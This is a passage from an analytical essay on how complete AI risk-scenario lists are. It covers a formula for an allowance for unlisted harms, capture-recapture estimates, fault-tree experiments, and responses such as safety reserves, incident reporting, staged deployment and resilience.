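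Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their scope in the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but they now leave these to other bodies, such as a new United Nations panel, and concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI.

Today's sets of AI risk scenarios are therefore probably much more complete for sudden disasters than for slow ones. A broad reading of the Code would cover many diffuse harms, but it leaves the company to decide which to pursue.

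### Adding an allowance for unlisted harms

Let u be the share of the total risk that comes from unlisted scenarios, so that completeness is 1 − u. The listed scenarios then account for 1 − u of the total, which gives:

total risk = listed risk / (1 − u)

If the listed scenarios add up to a 1% chance of disaster, the total depends on u as follows:

| Unlisted share (u) | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
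| 0.3 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 10% |

The total rises steeply as u approaches 1, so the expected total depends on how uncertain u is as well as on its average. Suppose u is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Its average, 0.5, gives a total of 2%, but the two possible totals are 1.1% and 10%, which average 5.6%.

The historical miss rate, a little more than half, is a different quantity from u. The miss rate is the share of technologies whose largest harm was missing from the list, while u is the share of one technology's risk that is missing. The risk list for cars in 1901 included crashes but not smog or lead, which caused about 22% of the deaths that Miner and colleagues attributed to cars in 2019. Cars therefore count as a hit because their largest harm was listed, but u was about 0.22. Electricity counts as a miss, and its u was about 0.98, judging by American deaths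 from coal particles, shocks and home fires.

If m is the miss rate, the average value of u is:

u = m × (u after a miss) + (1 − m) × (u after a hit)

With a miss rate of 58% and the figures for electricity and cars, this gives 0.66. That is probably too high for AI. The lists of AI's dangers are longer, and electricity is an extreme case, partly because precautions prevented so many shocks. Lowering the miss rate to 30% and the value of u after a miss to 0.6 gives 0.33. On these assumptions, the total risk would be one and a half to three times the listed risk. This is a rough guide, because it relies on two old technologies and covers all harms, while the companies' frameworks cover only catastrophes.

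The formula also needs a starting number. Anthropic's February report rates the risk of sabotage in words, as "very low but not negligible", and the Code accepts such ratings as well as percentages. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a method for calculating an overall figure, in which assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each step.

### How nuclear analysts handle the gap

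Nuclear analysts divide missing scenarios into two groups. The first contains gaps they know about, such as earthquakes or fires that a particular model leaves out, and they can study these separately or estimate an upper limit. The second contains scenarios nobody has thought of, which they can't estimate. For these, regulators rely on safety margins and "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection that should not all fail together.

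A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed why the layers matter. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. The government's main study of reactor risk, then in draft, contained little analysis of fires. The operators still kept the reactor cool by using pumps meant for other jobs.

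### Counting what two lists both missed

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching a second batch and seeing how many have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many AI risk scenarios are missing from both of two lists.

Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios and another lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it found half of all the scenarios there are, its 30 imply a total of 60:

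total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different scenarios between them (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are on neither.

This method works only if the teams compiled their lists independently. If the second team also copied ten scenarios from the first, each list would have 40 scenarios, with 30 shared, and the estimated total would fall to 40 × 40 / 30, or about 53. The two lists together would still contain 50 different scenarios, so the estimated number missing would fall from ten to about three.

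AI companies and regulators borrow heavily from each other. Anthropic published the first framework of its kind in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta's framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the EU Code. The Code's four required risks are all among the eight headings of the international report, so capture-recapture would give a total of 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, which would imply that the international report had missed nothing.

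If both teams find the obvious scenarios and neither can think of the obscure ones, their lists will also overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low even without copying. Capture-recapture is most useful when the lists come from very different methods, such as expert reviews and complaints from the public. Even then, it estimates only the number of scenarios, and the ten missing ones could account for almost any share of the risk.

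### The car that won't start

People are bad at noticing that a list is incomplete. Baruch Fischhoff, who ran the hindsight experiments, tested this with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with six branches for specific causes, such as the battery or the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

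People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches 39% of failures, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. A third group, whose tree lacked the branches for the battery, the fuel system and other engine trouble, should have put about 61% there but put 23%.

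Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. The psychologists Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people partly make up for a missing branch by interpreting the others more broadly, for example by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. If so, the neglect was less severe than it looks, but the participants still had a poor idea of what the tree left out.

If people overlook what is missing from an AI risk list as easily as they did with these trees, an expert's feeling that the list "looks complete" is weak evidence that it is. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two. Anthropic's policy splits chemical and biological weapons across two of its four categories, which could make these weapons seem a larger share of the risk than they are. The company's August 2026 report combined the two categories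 again, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

### Preparing for a harm that nobody listed

The most direct response is to reserve part of the acceptable risk for unlisted scenarios. If a regulator would accept a total risk of 2% and expects half of it to come from unlisted scenarios, the risk from listed ones must stay below 1%. The Code already does something like this by requiring companies to include a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

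Assessors can also misjudge the harms they do list. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's safeguards that lasted eleven months. Anthropic had counted such filters among its main protections in February, and it disclosed the gap in the August report. An allowance for unlisted harms doesn't cover this kind of error, so assessors need a separate margin for it.

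A reserve makes companies more cautious but doesn't help them identify the harms they have missed, which monitoring after release can do. Under the Code, companies can collect users' complaints, watch public forums and support outside research, and they must take account of what they learn when they next look for risks. Such monitoring should catch harms that users notice. Finding harms that develop more slowly would require data that AI companies don't have. A cheap first step would be to add questions about AI use to existing health and employment surveys while many people still don't use AI.

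Someone also has to look at the results. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that at the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies, "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a foresight unit, much like the permanent board proposed in Ogburn's 1937 report.

Incident reporting is popular among specialists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an expert survey, recommends that the law require it, along with independent oversight and several layers of safeguards. The Code requires companies to report serious incidents and to keep relevant records beforehand, since evidence may be lost by the time anyone knows it matters. Reporting depends on an identifiable incident, so it mostly helps with acute harms.

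Staged deployment, where a company releases a model to a limited group first, reduces the damage from harms that appear quickly. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000 within a month. Releasing it to a million people first would harm about 100 before the company could react, while releasing it immediately to a billion would harm about 100,000. If the harm takes ten years to appear, a first stage of a few months would end before anyone could detect it. A company also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

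General resilience means limiting damage whatever its cause. A bank that delays large transfers to new recipients protects customers from scammers whether or not they use AI, and a hospital that can work on paper can cope with a cyberattack or a power cut. Of these responses, only resilience can reduce a sudden harm before anyone has identified it. It does much less against gradual harms, since no backup system would have protected children from lead in the air. Companies also have little reason to pay for it, because most of the benefit goes to others.

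Staged release and resilience look most useful for sudden harms, and long-term measurement by people outside AI companies is the best hope for diffuse ones.

### Is the allowance arbitrary?

Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows u. A regulator who dislikes AI could set it at 0.99 and ban almost anything, while a company could set it at 0.05 to look careful. A made-up number may also make an estimate seem more scientific than it is.

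An assessor who treats the listed risk as the total is assuming that the unlisted risk is zero. That is almost certainly wrong, since even the list for cars, which included the largest harm, left out about a fifth of the deaths. The assessor could instead say that the figure covers only the listed risks. That would be honest, but the fault-tree experiment suggests that readers would soon forget that the figure was incomplete.

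A better way to avoid choosing is to work out how large u would have to be to change the decision:

break-even u = 1 − listed risk / acceptable risk

If the listed risk is 1% and the acceptable limit is 1.5%, the break-even value is one third. The regulator then only has to judge whether more than a third of the total risk is likely to be unlisted. If the limit were 20%, the break-even value would be 95%, and disagreement about u would seldom matter. The allowance for unlisted risk cancels out when a regulator compares two similar models with equally complete lists, but not when it compares AI with an older technology whose harms people have had decades to discover.

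Assessors should add the reserve to a best estimate, because if they have already assumed the worst about every listed scenario, adding a large reserve could count the same caution twice. They can also reduce u by finding more scenarios. Touzet and colleagues argue that tracing how a danger could lead to harm reduces uncertainty about AI even when there is little historical data. That is probably true of the dangers assessors trace, but tracing them can also make assessors more confident that they have found every danger.
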